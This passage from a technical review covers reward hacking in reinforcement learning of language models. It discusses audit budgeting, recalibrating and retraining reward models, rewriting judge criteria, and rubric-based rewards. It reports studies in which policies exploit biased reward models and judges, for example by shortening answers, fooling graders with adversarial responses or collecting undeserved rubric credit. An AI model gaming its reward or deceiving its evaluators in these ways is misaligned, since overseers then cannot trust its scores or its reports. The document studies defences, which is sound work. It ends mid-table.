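A unit test might cost a fraction of a cent for a short function and several dollars for a large software project. If developers want to estimate the reward model's average error, they should take both the likely error and the price into account. Let $\sigma_i$ be the typical size of the residual for response $i$ (the square root of its expected square), $c_i$ the price of checking it, and $\pi_i$ its audit rate. The part of the estimate's variance that depends on the audit rates is proportional to $\sum_i \sigma_i^2/\pi_i$,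 and the expected bill is $\sum_i c_i\pi_i$. For a budget $B$, setting the derivative of

$$\sum_i \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\pi_i} + \lambda\left(\sum_i c_i\pi_i - B\right)$$

to zero gives $\sigma_i^2/\pi_i^2 = \lambda c_i$, and therefore

$$\pi_i = B\,\frac{\sigma_i/\sqrt{c_i}}{\sum_j \sigma_j\sqrt{c_j}}$$

Each response's audit rate is proportional to the likely size of its residual divided by the square root of the cost of checking it. If two responses have the same likely residual but one costs 100 times as much to check, its audit rate is a tenth of the other's. Developers cap any rate above 1 at 1 and divide the rest of the budget among the other responses by the same rule.

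Suppose 9,000 short programs cost $0.05 each to check and have residuals of about 0.3, while 1,000 long ones cost $5 each and have residuals of about 0.5. The budget is $500.

| Rule | Audit rate, short programs | Audit rate, long programs | Standard error of the pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rates | 9.2% | 9.2% | 1.0 points |
| Proportional to residual | 5.7% | 9.5% | 1.3 points |
| Residual divided by root of price | 39.0% | 6.5% | 0.7 points |

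Concentrating checks on likely errors, without considering how much of the budget each check uses, does worse than checking everything at the same rate, because the long programs take up nearly the whole budget.

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, considered a related question: how many responses to score cheaply, and what share of them to check. With $c_g$ for the price of a cheap score and $c_h$ for that of a check, the best constant audit rate is

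$$\pi = \sqrt{\frac{c_g}{c_h}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{MSE}}{\mathrm{Var}(H)-\mathrm{MSE}}}$$

where MSE is the mean squared residual and $\mathrm{Var}(H)$ the variance of the verdicts. If the MSE comes too close to that variance, the cheap scores are not worth using and developers should check every response. In the earlier example, with a pass rate of 68%, a mean residual of −0.12 and a standard deviation of 0.35, the MSE is 0.137 and the variance 0.218. If generating and scoring a response costs one 500th as much as a check, the best rate is about 6%, and a given precision costs about a third less than with checks alone. If it costs a tenth as much, the best rate is 41%.

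The formula suits a separate evaluation of a checkpoint, where developers can choose how many responses to generate. During training, the number of rollouts is already set, and Angelopoulos and colleagues leave that case to future work.

Their method can also vary the audit rate between responses, in proportion to the expected size of the error, up to a maximum of 1. They tested it on comparisons between GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, with a small fine-tuned model as the cheap rater and the majority verdict of ten runs of a larger model as the expensive one. The method needed about 40% of the budget that the expensive rater alone would have needed to estimate the win rate with a typical error of five percentage points. That result relied on settings learned from comparisons between other models, and the improvement was smaller when the researchers estimated the settings from 200 fully checked examples.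 Varying the rate often worked little better than the best constant rate, because the cheap rater's uncertainty did not predict its actual errors well.

Ma and Candès address that weakness in OPAL. Setting a separate audit rate for every response makes the result sensitive to each faulty uncertainty estimate, so they fit a smooth curve that converts uncertainty into an audit rate and choose the curve with the lowest estimated variance. In a test on chest X-rays, they compared how common an enlarged heart was in patients above and below 40. Random labelling without predictions would have needed nearly three times as many labels to be about as precise. OPAL assumes that every label has the same price. Weighting each audit rate by the label's price in the budget constraint would be a small change and keep the optimisation problem convex, but neither study tested prices that differ between responses.

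The square-root rule is for measuring error. If the aim is instead to stop training from reinforcing hacks, the total benefit under the objective Li and colleagues used is the sum of the advantage that each audited group removes from hacks. When prices differ, developers should therefore start with the groups that offer the largest reduction per dollar. A group whose checks cost 100 times as much must offer 100 times the reduction to get the same priority.

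## Using check results to correct the reward model

Lowering the reward of a caught hack leaves the reward model unchanged, so the model will still overrate similar hacks, and any that the checks miss will be rewarded. Developers can also use check results to repair the reward model by rescaling its scores, retraining it on checked responses or, if it is a judge, rewriting the criteria in its prompt.

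| Repair | What goes in | What changes | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaling | Scores and verdicts for a few hundred responses | A formula applied to each score | The formula corrects only the biases it measures |
| Retraining | Passing and failing responses | The network's parameters | Scores get worse on responses that no check covers |
| Rewriting | Cases the judge got wrong | The text of the criteria | A new criterion spoils judgements that were right |

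In the main experiments on rescaling and retraining, the proxy was a learned network that predicts whether an answer is correct, not a reward model trained on preferences. The work on rewriting used judges and did not train a policy.

### Rescaling the scores

PPO trains a value network, or critic, to predict reward, and developers usually discard it after training. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, kept one and used it as a reward model. It had learned from 563,200 responses to mathematics problems, each marked correct or incorrect by an answer-matching program, so its score for a response approximates the probability that the answer is correct. They froze the critic and trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on its scores.

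A correct response outscored an incorrect one 96% of the time, but the network also tended to give shorter responses higher scores. Among responses to the same problem with the same outcome, score and length had a correlation of −0.43. When the raw score was the reward, the policy largely stopped reasoning. Within 100 steps, its responses became 73% shorter and held-out accuracy fell by 17 points. By step 230, accuracy had fallen by 32 points. The average score went from overstating the share of correct responses by 0.19 to overstating it by 0.70. This run used an earlier policy and value network, and a higher length limit, than the rest of the study. With the later policy and value network, training on the raw score still shortened responses by 35% in 87 steps.

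The researchers prevented this with a two-part calibration, which they fitted to 512 checked responses from the starting policy. They began by measuring the length bias separately for correct and incorrect responses. Long responses really are wrong more often, and a correction for the overall trend would erase that information. For example, suppose 90 of 100 short responses and 10 of 100 long ones are correct, with these average scores:

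| | Short | Long | All lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Incorrect | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Short responses score 0.02 above average among correct responses and 0.18 above average among incorrect ones. The mean, 0.10, is the offset for short responses, and the same calculation gives −0.10 for long ones. After subtracting the offsets, correct responses score 0.80 and incorrect ones 0.25 at either length. Subtracting each length's overall average score instead would put long correct responses 0.44 above short correct ones, and the policy would learn to write long responses.

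The study used ten length bands. The calibration then turns the corrected score into a pass or a fail:

$$\hat r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } v - b(\ell) > \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $v$ is the raw score, $b(\ell)$ is the offset for a response of length $\ell$, and $\tau$ is a threshold at which 53.5% of responses pass, the same share that pass the real check. The calibrated verdict matched the real check on 93.4% of the 512 responses.

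Three runs with this reward stayed stable for 310 to 378 steps. After 300 steps, one of the policies averaged 41.1% on four tests, compared with 41.8% for a policy trained with the real check on every response and 40.0% for the starting policy. Since even the real check added less than two points, the comparison is better evidence of stability than of how well the calibrated score works as a training signal.

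Both parts of the calibration were necessary. With a fixed threshold of 0.6 and no length offsets, responses became 20% shorter in 100 steps and accuracy fell by four points. The next table shows runs that used the corrected score as the reward, without a threshold. Accuracy is on AIME 2026, a set of 30 competition problems, with eight attempts at each. The starting policy scored 21.2%.

| Reward | Change in response length | Highest accuracy | Final accuracy |
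|---|---|---|---|
| Score, no length correction | −35% | 23.8 | 17.1 |
| Score, weak correction | −4% | 24.2 | 22.1 |
| Score, medium correction | +13% | 25.4 | 19.6 |
| Score, strong correction | +34% | 29.2 | 16.2 |
| Calibrated pass or fail (mean of three runs) | −2% to −7% | 25.7 | 21.2 |
| Real check on every response | About 0 | 25.0 | 21.7 |

Without a threshold, the policy exploited any remaining length bias, whether it favored longer or shorter responses. Adding a threshold leaves the policy little to gain from exploiting the bias, because a response that scores far above the threshold gets no more reward than one that scores just above it.

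The strong correction also produced the highest peak, which suggests that the threshold discards useful information. But by the end of that run, the policy was restating its answer 68 times per response, up from about two at the start. Rescaling can only correct a bias that has been measured, and an audit of average bias would have missed this one because the average raw score stayed within 0.075 of the true solve rate throughout.

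A calibration also becomes outdated. The calibrated reward at first passed up to one percentage point more responses than the real check, but by step 300 it passed about five points more. The network still ranked responses as well as before, but the best threshold for the raw score moved between 0.33 and 0.64 over the stable runs. Refitting on fresh checks is an obvious remedy, but the researchers fitted their calibration only once. In another run, the real check supplied the reward for a random half of the responses, and the excess pass rate on the other half ended at 2.6 points.

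A reward model trained on preferences would be harder to calibrate this way. Its training fixes only the gaps between scores for responses to the same prompt, so a single threshold could pass every response to one prompt and none to another. The responses to each prompt would then be tied with one another.

### Retraining on checked responses

Retraining can change any part of the reward model's ranking, including errors that nobody has identified. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) retrained its reward model at every step of policy training. The model has 1.5 billion parameters and estimates the probability that a response is correct, given the question and a reference answer. It was first trained on 58,700 responses on which a language-model judge agreed with Math-Verify, an answer-matching program.

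Like other answer-matching programs, Math-Verify makes mostly false failures. On a test set of 1,098 labelled responses, 345 of the 360 it accepted were correct, but so were 204 of the 738 it rejected. The method therefore doesn't use rejected responses from the policy as examples of wrong answers. Each training step works as follows:

1. The policy writes 16 responses to each problem, the reward model scores them, and GRPO updates the policy.
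2. For each problem, the method picks at random one response that Math-Verify accepts.
3. An assistant language model rewrites this response so that it ends in a wrong answer, and repeats the attempt until Math-Verify rejects the result.
4. The reward model trains on the pair. The method skips problems that yield no valid pair.

With $R$ for the reward model's raw score, $y^+$ for the accepted response and $y^-$ for the rewritten one, the training loss is

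$$-\log \sigma\left(R(y^+) - R(y^-)\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry loss used for ordinary preference data. Its gradient with respect to the gap between the two scores has magnitude $1-\sigma(\text{gap})$. This is 0.88 for a pair that the reward model ranks wrongly by two points and 0.05 for a pair that it ranks correctly by three, so updates come mostly from the model's mistakes.

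Hong and colleagues compared this method with two baselines, one that used Math-Verify as the reward and one that used the same reward model without updating it. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 54.6 | 38.5 |
| Math-Verify | 57.5 | 42.2 |
| Fixed reward model | 29.2 | 24.8 |
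| Reward model updated at every step | 58.0 | 42.7 |

For Qwen with the fixed reward model, the paper reports an average of 38.9%, but the five individual scores average 29.2%. Both figures indicate that performance collapsed. Around step 120, the average training reward jumped to nearly 1 while accuracy on one of the tests fell from 58% to below 52%. With an updated reward model, the training reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy kept rising.

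The updates clearly prevented the collapse, but the advantage over Math-Verify alone is only half a point for each policy. The method also needs a reference answer for every problem and runs Math-Verify throughout training, so it doesn't reduce the number of checks. HERO needs the same information, but it keeps the reward model fixed and uses the check to limit the model's influence.

It is unclear why the updates work. The training pairs use rewritten versions of correct answers as negative examples, not the policy's actual hacks. The two baselines can't show whether the content of those pairs matters or whether any regular change to the reward model would make it harder to exploit. If a check seldom rejects correct responses, developers could use a more direct method and pair each hack it catches with a passing response to the same prompt.

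The reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set was 89.4% before training and stayed at about 89.7% during it. Hong and colleagues present this as evidence that the updates did not destabilise the model. The result also shows that such a test set can reveal little, because the original model scored almost the same on it and still led to a collapse.

Moonshot AI's technical report on its Kimi K2 model (July 2025) describes a more ambitious design, in which results on verifiable prompts are used to update a critic that also scores open-ended responses. This works only if better judgement on verifiable prompts also improves judgement of open-ended responses. The Cooper experiments don't show whether it does, because they tested the reward model only on mathematics. Researchers could test this directly by training two critics, one with the updates and one without, and comparing how often each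 agrees with people about open-ended responses.

### What a moving reward model can break

A reward model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training it on mathematics can change its scores for medical advice or fiction. If only 20% of prompts have checks, the checks will not detect errors introduced in the other 80%. Developers can look for these errors by holding out human comparisons from the unchecked areas and testing the reward model on them after each update. Suppose accuracy on 2,000 comparisons falls from 75% to 70%. Sampling error is about one point, so the update has almost certainly made the model less accurate in those areas, even if it now agrees with the checks more often.

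Forgetting can also happen within the checked domain. Suppose the policy first learns to get high scores by writing long answers. Developers retrain the reward model on those answers, and the policy switches to making confident but unsupported claims. If the next round of retraining uses only the new failures, the reward model may stop penalising length, and long answers would get high scores again. Mixing earlier failures into each round makes this cycle less likely.

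Updating the reward model also makes the reward curve harder to interpret. A rise in average reward could mean that the policy has improved or that the reward model now gives the same responses higher scores. Scoring a saved set of responses with both the old and the new reward model separates the two effects.

Retraining helps only if the labels come from a source more reliable than the reward model being corrected. In *No More Stale Feedback* (2026), an agent and a model that gives it feedback both learn from the same external reward model. The paper acknowledges that if this reward model is biased, the feedback model may learn its biases and pass them on to the agent. Yang and colleagues warn more generally that a policy and its evaluator can adapt to each other while performance by independent criteria stagnates or declines.

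### Rewriting a judge's criteria

Developers can change a judge's standards by editing its prompt, without changing its parameters. People can then read exactly what has changed, but a sentence added to fix one mistake can cause another. In *Reward Engine*, Feng, Qi and colleagues (2026) address this by testing every fix against earlier cases, as programmers do when they change software.

Their system scores agents' work on office tasks, such as reconciling spreadsheets. Language models write criteria for each task and attach a procedure to each criterion. The procedure may be a program or a judge that must first locate the relevant evidence. For example, if a weekly report claims a completion rate of 92%, the procedure recalculates the rate from the source rows, finds 78%, and records both figures with its verdict. A judge that only read the report might have accepted the claim.

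Before using the criteria, the system tries to break them. It creates cases that should pass, cases with a deliberate error, and near misses, and other language models label these cases without seeing the criteria. When a verdict disagrees with a label, the system proposes a repair and reruns all the accumulated cases. It accepts the repair only if

- every case that the old criteria judged correctly is still correct,
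- at least one of the new failures is fixed, and
- no case is left without a verdict.

Suppose the old criteria agree with the labels on 34 of 40 cases. A repair that agrees on 38 fails the test if it no longer agrees on one of the original 34. A repair that agrees on 35, including all the original 34, passes if it leaves no case undecided. The rule rejects some repairs that would raise overall agreement, but it guarantees that accepted repairs never lose a case that earlier criteria got right.

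Feng and colleagues point out that the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the labels. They did not measure the accuracy of the language models that produced the labels, and the rule preserves wrong labels as firmly as right ones. The guarantee also covers only the recorded cases and doesn't apply to larger revisions between rounds of work. Within a round the criteria stay fixed, so an apparent improvement can't come from a change in the criteria. However, a policy trained against fixed criteria for a long time could still learn to exploit them.

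On two benchmarks, the finished criteria did not reverse the benchmark grader's ranking in 82.3% and 80.5% of pairs of outputs. The criteria may have been developed using some of the same outputs, so these figures do not measure accuracy on new ones. Using the criteria to revise and select outputs raised the average score by 2.0 points out of 100 on one benchmark, with a 95% interval of 0.9 to 3.2, and by 1.2 points on the other, where the interval includes zero. These gains come from the whole system, so they provide little evidence about the acceptance rule's own effect.

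Criteria can also lose their value as an agent's behaviour changes. In *When the Critic Falls Behind*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied agents whose model weights stay fixed while a program edits the surrounding harness: the instructions, tools and memory. The criteria guide these edits rather than serving as a training reward. The system drafts new criteria from failed runs, and a judge marks each criterion as satisfied, violated or not applicable in every run, without knowing whether the run succeeded.

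The system compares these marks with the actual outcomes to find which criteria are useful. A criterion violated in 12 of 20 failed runs and 2 of 20 successful ones helps to explain failure. The system rejects a criterion violated in 12 of 20 failed runs and 12 of 20 successful ones, because it does not help to explain failure. It also favours criteria that cover many current failures or reveal new ones, and penalises those that duplicate others. A criterion can look useful by luck after a few runs, so the system ranks each one by a cautious estimate, the 20th percentile of its likely usefulness.

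When the failures that led to a criterion disappear, the system deactivates the criterion instead of deleting it, and reactivates it if the failures return. This is a sensible defence against forgetting. But a system that keeps only criteria that predict a check's outcome will discard those about qualities the check can't measure, such as tact.

### Why some checks must be held out

Once developers have used a set of checks to correct a reward model, they can't use the same checks to tell whether the correction worked. Suppose the model's scores average 0.80, and 400 checks show that the true pass rate is about 0.68. A large network can learn those 400 verdicts almost perfectly without improving much on other responses. After retraining, its mean residual on the 400 would be close to zero. If its average score on all responses were 0.78, adding that residual would give an estimated pass rate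 of 0.78. Fresh checks might instead show a mean residual of −0.10, which brings the estimate back to 0.68.

The risk of overfitting grows with the number of parameters the correction can adjust. *Unlocking the Critic* measures its 93.4% agreement on the same 512 responses it uses to fit the calibration, but the calibration has only ten offsets and one threshold, so the figure is probably only slightly too high. If the correction instead retrained a network with billions of parameters, agreement on the fitting responses could be much higher than on new ones.

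Chen and colleagues show that results on the tasks used for improvement can be quite misleading. They divided their tasks into a set for finding failures, a validation set for choosing between proposed edits to the harness, and a test set for the final results. The system adopted an edit only if it raised the average validation score by more than 0.05. The table gives average success rates for agents based on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Meta-Harness is an earlier method that also edits the harness.

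| Method | Tasks used for improvement | Test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified agent | 54.6 | 44.2 |
| Meta-Harness | 60.7 | 46.5 |
| Evolving criteria | 62.4 | 53.7 |

Meta-Harness and evolving criteria score less than two points apart on the tasks used for improvement. On the test tasks, however, Meta-Harness improves on the unmodified agent by only 2.3 points, while evolving criteria improve on it by 9.5. With a second model, evolving criteria again have the best average on the test tasks, at 38.0% compared with 32.7% for the next-best method.

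Developers should split the checks into repair and held-out sets by prompt, because responses to the same prompt often share a mistake. If the reward model is trained on one of these responses, the others are not fully new test cases. Holding out more checks leaves fewer for the repair, but a small held-out set gives an imprecise estimate of agreement. With 90% agreement on 100 held-out checks, the 95% confidence interval is about six percentage points either way. If developers use the held-out results to choose between repairs, they need different checks for the final evaluation, because the chosen repair may fit the held-out checks better than new ones.

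The held-out responses must also come from the conditions in which the reward model will be used. *Unlocking the Critic* tested whether a value network could judge responses limited to 1,024 tokens. Among longer responses cut to that length, 88% of those the network scored above the threshold were correct. When the policy generated responses under the limit, hardly any reached an answer, and the figure was 21%. Training under that limit raised the solve rate on the training problems from 5.5% to 19.3%, while accuracy on test problems with a normal limit fell from 49.1% to 39.1%.

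Developers need both fresh random checks and an archive of past hacks. The random checks measure the reward model's current error, but they may miss an old hack that has become rare. Developers can use the archive to test whether the reward model still detects past hacks, though not to estimate how often those hacks occur now. Neither method reveals a hack that passes the check itself.

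## Constitutional and rubric-based training, where few principles can be checked

Most experiments so far used mathematics or code, where a program can check every answer. Developers of a general assistant also want it to follow written principles, such as being honest and avoiding harm, but programs can check few of these. A judge or a learned reward model has to score the rest.

### From written principles to rewards

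Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known method, which uses a short list of written principles, the *constitution*, and no human labels of harmful responses. In the first stage of training, the language model criticised its own responses according to a principle and rewrote them, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the revisions. In the second stage, a language model compared pairs of responses and chose the one that better followed a principle. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices and used it for reinforcement learning. In this stage, the constitution influenced the policy through a learned reward model, which a policy can exploit like any other.

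OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu and colleagues, 2024) keeps the rules separate from the reward model. Developers break their rules into short propositions, such as "the response contains an apology" or "the response uses judgemental language", and a language model decides which ones are true of a response. In a simplified example for requests the assistant should refuse, a short apology with a statement of inability scores 7. Each undesirable quality costs a point, and a response with disallowed content scores 1. The researchers use rankings like these to fit the weights $w_i$ in

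$$R = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i \phi_i$$

where $R_{\text{helpful}}$ comes from a reward model trained only for helpfulness, and $\phi_i$ measures whether proposition $i$ is true. This is a weighted sum, so a high enough helpfulness score can outweigh a broken rule. Despite the name, the rules are not verifiable constraints, because a language model decides whether a response follows them.

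In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models. Anthropic says it uses the document at various stages of training, and that Claude uses it to construct synthetic training data. According to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026), the company also uses it to rank responses. The constitution relies more on reasoning from principles than on rigid rules, though it keeps a few hard constraints, such as a ban on helping with biological weapons. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that models should "generalize and apply broad principles rather than mechanically follow specific rules". Anthropic wrote the constitution for its general-access models and notes that some specialised models do not fully fit it.

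Broad principles may produce better behaviour in unfamiliar situations, but they are harder to audit. A program can test whether a response cites two sources, but not whether it shows good judgement. Even the ban on weapons assistance requires someone to decide whether a response would really help.

A *rubric* is more specific than a constitution. It lists weighted criteria, usually for one prompt, and a judge marks each as met or not. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) writes the reward as

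$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $s_k$ is 1 if the judge considers it met and 0 otherwise. Suppose a medical rubric gives 5 points for naming the right drug, 3 for warning about an interaction and 2 for explaining when to see a doctor. A response that omits the warning gets 0.7. Some criteria in a rubric may be testable by a program even when the whole response is not.

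### Splitting one principle into testable parts

The principle "do not fabricate sources" contains at least three requirements.

| Requirement | Who or what can test it |
|---|---|
| The cited work exists | A program that looks up the title, authors and year |
| The quotation appears in the work | A program that searches the text |
| The work supports the claim | A judge or a person who reads both |

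Suppose a response claims that a drug prevents migraines, cites a real trial and quotes the sentence "monthly headache days fell from eight to six". The title, authors and year match a library record, and the sentence appears word for word in the paper, so the response passes both checks. But the paper's next sentence reports the same fall among patients who took a placebo. The trial gives no evidence that the drug works, so the response has invented the support for its claim. A policy rewarded only for passing the two checks could learn to attach real quotations to claims they don't support.

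The checks can also reject honest citations, for example when a program cannot open an article behind a paywall.

Judging support is difficult even with a language model. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a study of agents that write research reports, uses a judge to assess whether each cited passage is relevant to its claim. The judge's instructions define a passage as relevant if it supports some key points of the claim and irrelevant if the two are almost unrelated. The migraine quotation would probably count as relevant, because it comes from a trial of the drug and reports fewer headaches. A stricter judge would need to read the surrounding text and decide whether it supports the whole claim.

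*Chaining the Evidence* (2026) narrows the judgement by breaking synthetic questions into single factual statements. The answer to each question depends on several hidden people, places or things. To earn full credit, an agent must identify these hidden items, cite web pages that support each statement, and connect the supported statements in a chain that leads to the final answer. This works because the structure of a synthetic question determines which facts the agent must find. There is no such list of required facts for a user's question about, for example, migraines.

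### Sending each criterion to a program or a judge

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides whole rubrics in this way. Its method, RLR³, trains models that answer questions about images. If a criterion requires a particular value, such as a departure time of 14:35, a language model extracts the value from the response and a program compares it with the correct one. If a criterion requires an explanation, a judge compares the response with a reference text and gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1.

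The extractor is never given the correct value, because it might copy that value when the response doesn't contain it. Neither the extractor nor the judge is given the image, because either might work out the answer from it and credit the response. The rubrics also must not present a language model's judgement as a programmatic check. For example, a program could confirm that a language model had written "true" next to "the response correctly describes the man's hat", but the language model would still have decided whether the description was correct.

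Each criterion is either essential or additional. The reward is a weighted sum of the scores, but it drops to zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5 or if two or more essential criteria earn only partial credit. Like the gate described earlier, this rule prevents high scores on other criteria from making up for a wrong answer.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B on three sets of problems. The table compares average scores on 15 benchmarks after training with either RLR³ or only a check of the final answer. Before this training, the model scored 73.5.

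| Training problems | Answer check alone | RLR³ |
|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 76.4 | 77.7 |
| OpenMMR | 76.4 | 78.1 |
| DeepVision | 77.4 | 78.2 |

The improvement is consistent but small. Each score comes from the best of ten checkpoints, which the researchers selected on the same benchmarks, so all the trained models probably look somewhat better than they are. The comparison also doesn't show how much it helps to use programs where possible, because the researchers did not train a policy with a judge scoring every criterion. RLR³ may have done better simply because its rubrics reward more than the final answer.

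The evidence for the programs comes from a test of the grader, in which Yu and colleagues created 1,000 defective responses and measured how often the grader gave undeserved credit. They compared the full design with versions that each lacked one safeguard.

| Grader | Accuracy on ordinary responses | Undeserved credit: no final answer | Wrong but plausible | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full design | 95.0% | 11.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
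| Grader sees the image | 94.9% | 14.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |
| Extractor sees the correct value | 94.6% | 15.7% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
| No programs | 95.3% | 15.1% | 7.1% | 21.2% |

All four versions did equally well on ordinary responses, so a standard accuracy test would not have shown the benefit of the safeguards. They differed by only a few points on defective responses, but training could repeatedly reinforce the errors behind those differences.

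Adversarial responses still easily fooled the full design, which gave undeserved credit on 21.4% of the criteria that programs checked and 13.7% of those left to the judge. A program compares two values reliably, but here a language model extracts one of them, and an adversarial response can cause it to extract the wrong value. An audit that relies on such extraction is therefore less trustworthy than one in which a program reads the answer directly.

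### How policies exploit judges and rubrics

A policy can exploit a rubric-based reward by misleading the judge, or by meeting the criteria while getting worse in ways they do not cover.

Judges often give credit for content that a response does not contain. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) gives an example in which the criterion required the response to ask where a patient lived. The response said only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge still gave it credit. To measure this error, Fan and Yoon used GPT-5.5 to delete the required content from 1,000 responses that had earned credit for a criterion. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted generic statements instead, the figures were 93.1% and 95.0%. The required content therefore affected the verdicts, but much less than it should have.

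Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often a judge wrongly gives credit as training proceeds. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. At regular intervals, they calculated the share of newly credited criteria that three stronger models all rejected. With GPT-4o-mini, the share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

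The errors fell into three groups of similar size. Judges accepted responses that met only part of a criterion, inferred statements that the response never made, or accepted content that was only roughly on topic. The damage also appeared on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, where the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini reached its best score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450.

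A judge may also reward features unrelated to the task. To study this under controlled conditions, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a known bias to a judge. A response earned a bonus of 0.5 if it contained certain words, used a certain format, praised itself or offered a blessing. They trained Qwen3-4B with each bonus on two datasets. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478.

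Exploitation started earlier when good responses already tended to contain the rewarded feature. The researchers measured this tendency over the first 60 steps with an odds ratio, which is above 1 if the feature is more common among good responses and below 1 if less common. On instruction-following tasks, exploitation began at step 116 for the favoured words, which had a ratio of 1.09, and at step 478 for self-praise, which had a ratio of 0.53. This resembles the leakage that Moya and colleagues described for weak tests, where reinforcing correct responses also makes hacks more likely. An audit could measure the same ratio for suspicious features early in training.

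Wang and colleagues also built an agent that searches training logs for signs of hacking. The agent has access to the prompts, rubrics, responses and total scores, but not the score without the bonus. Its estimates of when hacking began were off by 20 steps on average, while two simpler monitors missed three of the six cases. The comparison did not test for false alarms, because every run contained a hack.

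Accurate judging does not solve the problem if the rubric omits something important. Mahmoud and colleagues compared responses from before and after training on medical questions with GPT-OSS-120B. The three stronger models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the starting policy on 78.4% when they did not. Completeness rose by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

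The rubrics' content may explain this result. About 90% of their weight rewarded responses for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% rewarded them for avoiding errors or other faults. It is easier to list what an answer should mention than all the ways it could mislead. After training, responses met more of the criteria for inclusion (42.5%, up from 27.6%) but slightly fewer of the criteria for avoidance than before. The responses also grew longer and contained more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setup only once and did not test whether different weights would have prevented the decline.

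#### Defences that need no outside checks

*Rubric Dropout* removes some criteria at random at each training step, so the policy never optimises the same rubric twice. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faulty rubrics before training begins. Both defences may make hacking harder, but neither provides new evidence about whether a particular response is good.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning signal that also needs no outside judge. They add the rubric to the policy's instructions, sample ten responses to each prompt, and measure the probability the policy assigns to those responses with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to do what the rubric requires without seeing it. In all four main runs, the signal correlated with the stronger models' scores at 0.91 to 0.97. It doesn't contradict the impossibility results, because the rubric's text contains information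 about the task. But it depends on the policy interpreting the rubric correctly, and it can't reveal a requirement that the rubric omits.

Fan and Yoon add a partial check. Before training, a language model turns the facts a response should contain into multiple-choice questions. During training, a small model answers them using only the policy's response, and a program compares its answers with the correct ones. They discard questions that the small model can answer without the response. The check can show that a response contains a fact, but not that the rest of the response is true. Their full method also limits the credit for each criterion to the lowest of three scores, which rate whether the response meets the requirement, contains the relevant content and supports that content. The full method raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, by 6 to 20 points over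 training with an unchanged judge, but this gain can't be credited to the check alone.

### Fitting a judge's criteria to known outcomes

Programs can sometimes check the results of a task during development but not in use. For example, developers can let a customer-service agent change a test database and inspect the result, but they would not issue a real refund just to grade the agent. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, use checked outcomes to write better criteria for a judge that will later have to work without such outcomes. Their method, RubricForge, runs a judge on recorded tasks and compares its verdicts with the checked outcomes. A language model then revises the criteria based on the judge's mistakes. The researchers keep the version that agrees best with the outcomes of a separate set of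 tasks, and test it on new ones.

On customer-service tasks, the share of failed attempts wrongly passed fell from 17.3% with a generic judge to 11.5% with the fitted criteria. This is a reduction of one third, although Quinn and colleagues describe false passes as roughly half as frequent. The percentages imply that, out of 52 failures, the generic judge passed 9 and the fitted criteria passed 6, a difference of only three attempts. The improvement in overall agreement was not statistically significant. On a shopping task, the fitted criteria ranked results slightly better but estimated their absolute quality slightly less well.

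The approach is a reasonable way to use checks that developers can run only in a test environment. However, the experiments used the new criteria only to evaluate agents, so they do not show whether a policy trained on those criteria would learn to exploit them. The test tasks also resembled the tasks used to write the criteria, so the results cannot show whether criteria fitted to refunds and bookings would improve judgements of honesty or tact.

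### What the unchecked prompts could hide

Suppose programs can check responses to 20% of prompts, and 3% of those responses fail. These failures make up 0.6% of all responses. The other 80% of prompts might have no failures or nothing but failures, so the overall failure rate could be anywhere from 0.6% to 80.6%. In general, if $c$ is the share of prompts with checks and $f$ the failure rate among them, the overall rate $F$ satisfies

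$$cf \le F \le cf + (1-c)$$

The range is $1-c$ wide, so more checks on the same kinds of prompt do not narrow it, as with the untestable responses discussed earlier. Extending checks to 60% of prompts, with the same failure rate, would narrow it to 1.8% to 41.8%. Even the upper limit assumes that any response that passes its check follows every principle. If a response can have accurate citations and still give dangerous advice, the overall failure rate could be as high as 100%.

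Narrowing the range requires an assumption about how the two groups' failure rates are related. If responses to unchecked prompts fail $k$ times as often as responses to checked prompts, the overall failure rate is $f(c + (1-c)k)$.

| How often unchecked responses fail | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|
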